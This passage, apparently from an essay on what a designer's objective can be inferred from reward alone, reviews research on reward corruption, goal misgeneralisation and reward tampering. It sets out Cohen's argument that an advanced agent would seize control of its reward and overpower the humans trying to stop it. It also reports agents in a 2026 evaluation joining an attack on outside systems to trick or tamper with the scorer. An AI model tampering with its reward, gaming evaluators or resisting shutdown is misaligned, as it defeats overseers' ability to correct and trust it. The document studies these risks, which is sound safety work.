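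Such information could come from watching a supervisor act, from stories about what people value, or from a person's evaluation of a situation the agent isn't in. The guarantee suits faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is. Everitt and colleagues note that supervisors who make systematic mistakes probably require different assumptions. They also study agents that choose partly at random instead of always seeking the highest reward. This randomness can limit the damage if high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

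All of these remedies require knowledge that the observed rewards can't supply. If the designer is wrong about which states are safe, or about how many are corrupt, the agent can't discover the mistake from its rewards alone.

### Two models that fit the same reward history

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent would resolve this kind of ambiguity wrongly. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

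Suppose a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could believe that its reward is the number on the box, which Cohen calls the *distal* model, or the number the camera records, which he calls the *proximal* model. If nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models fit every reward the agent has received.

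The argument has six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen thinks it needs this ability to do well at unfamiliar tasks.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests its hypotheses when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It doesn't initially consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
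4. Testing is cheap. For example, the agent could hold up a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera.
5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, it can probably find some way to take control of its reward for good. Cohen thinks this would mean taking over the world, because people would otherwise switch the agent off.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat the people who tried to stop it.

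The first four premises imply that the agent runs the test. It then receives the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. With the last two premises, Cohen concludes that the agent would use all the resources it could get to protect the camera's view of a 1, leaving none for people to grow food.

The test with the paper produces new reward data, which in this case does resolve the ambiguity about what causes the reward. But the test can't reveal that the designer wanted the world to be good. If the agent assumes it should pursue whatever causes its reward, the test takes it further from her objective.

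#### Objections to the argument

Cohen himself describes agents for which some of the premises fail. He has designed an agent that violates the second premise. The third fails for an agent that only plays chess, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a model that includes the planet and the computer that runs the game. The fourth fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because a test would use up too much of the time it cares about. These exceptions suggest ways to build safer agents, but they don't show that the argument fails for agents that plan far ahead in the real world.

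One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times in training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could still believe that reward is what the camera sees, except when someone presses the button that cancels the reward. This model is a little more complicated than the one without the exception, and he thought it worth investigating whether enough such exceptions could make the agent reject the model.

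An earlier paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), makes the related assumption that any accurate world model with dangerous implications needs more memory than the true environment. If so, the probability that the agent settles on a harmless model approaches 1 as its preference for low-memory models grows stronger. The agent's rewards can't confirm this assumption either.

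Alex Turner raises a more fundamental objection in his essay "Reward is not the optimization target". Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, but this needn't produce an agent that *wants* reward. An interviewer compared training to breeding from the best-behaved dog in each litter, which could produce obedient dogs that know nothing about the breeder's criteria.

Cohen answers that to succeed in one unfamiliar video game after another, an agent must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. It could then interfere with that observation. He also doubts that an agent could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to.

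His answer is convincing for agents that have to work out their goals as they go, but less so for an agent trained on one fixed task. Even an agent that knows exactly what causes its reward may not pursue it, just as someone can be certain a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it.

In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx offers another reply, comparing reward to the image on the retina. We use that image to judge how far away an object is, but our judgement is about the object. An agent that treats reward as evidence of value would dismiss a reward it had manufactured, as we dismiss an optical illusion once we know what causes it. This would stop an agent from holding up the paper to get a 1, but it wouldn't help the robot in the shower, which doesn't know that its sensor is faulty. The agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorem also treats reward only as evidence, and it can still lose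 nearly everything.

### What an overseer can't read from the training reward

The dispute over whether trained agents want reward is partly empirical. An overseer who knows exactly which reward a system was trained on may still not know what the system will pursue, because several goals would have earned the same reward in training.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth a reward of 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin in testing, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

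Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it then picked the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fits "find yellow things" and "find lines" equally well.

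A third experiment distinguished pursuing a reward from pursuing the means to it. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

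A trained agent may not even have a single goal. In CoinRun, the part of the agent that estimated future reward had learned to associate reward with a location, but the part that chose its actions had not.

#### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies whether a different training objective would help. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1 training level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training that gets within 0.1% of the best average might never correct this behaviour. But the agent loses all the reward in that one level, so the mistake counts in full when training minimises the largest expected regret in any level.

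The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly generated levels, though they didn't always find the policy the theory requires. The approach also needs some levels where the two goals require different behaviour. If the coin is at the end of every level, a policy that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level can both have zero regret.

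Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents prefer when training hasn't settled the matter. They trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in mazes. Twelve had one goal object, and the other 96 had one followed by another. Each agent then faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen.

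The agents' preferences between these objects were largely consistent, though nothing in training required this. Brown and Young scored each object using three quarters of an agent's pairs. In 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. An overseer who saw this consistency might assume that the training reward had specified the agent's preferences.

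The agents' preferences depended on their whole history. Features of the first goal object kept some of their value after the second stage of training, even if the second object didn't share them. If the objects shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned to value the second object's other feature much less. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

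Shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had followed colour, so an overseer can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will pick up. But with a larger set of agents, Brown and Young predicted preferences in new situations from an agent's training history, using a simple model with only a few variables. They used small networks in simple mazes and fitted the model to the behaviour of many similar agents, information that a reward function doesn't contain.

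In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, reported on a case beyond such toy settings, in which agents joined an attack on outside systems during an evaluation. The most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

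### What "alone" leaves out

These limits apply to a learner that has only reward to go on, and most learners have more. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained in levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then continued learning in levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent received no reward information in the new levels, but it learned to go for the coin.

An agent that sees the new levels can learn that "get the coin" and "reach the end" are different goals, but it needs other information to favour one of them. A person could supply that information in a single bit by answering "coin or wall?" Alice's assistant could ask whether she would like ice cream that was as healthy as vegetables.

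The content of a task can also help reveal the designer's objective. If a game puts a shiny coin at the end of an obstacle course, the objective probably involves the coin. If the designer's code calls the reward "parcel_delivered", a learner that understands English has good reason to think she cares about the parcel and not the blue door. A learner that receives only the reward values would miss this clue, because the name doesn't affect them.

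Prior knowledge can also make a learner confident about its designer's objective when the reward can't. Suppose a learner knows that 99 out of 100 people who send a robot down a corridor with a parcel want the parcel delivered, and the rest only want to test the robot. If both kinds of designer give a reward of 10 for arriving, seeing that reward leaves the odds at 99 to 1. The learner's confidence comes entirely from what it believed beforehand, so if it is wrong about why people send parcels, no amount of reward will correct it.
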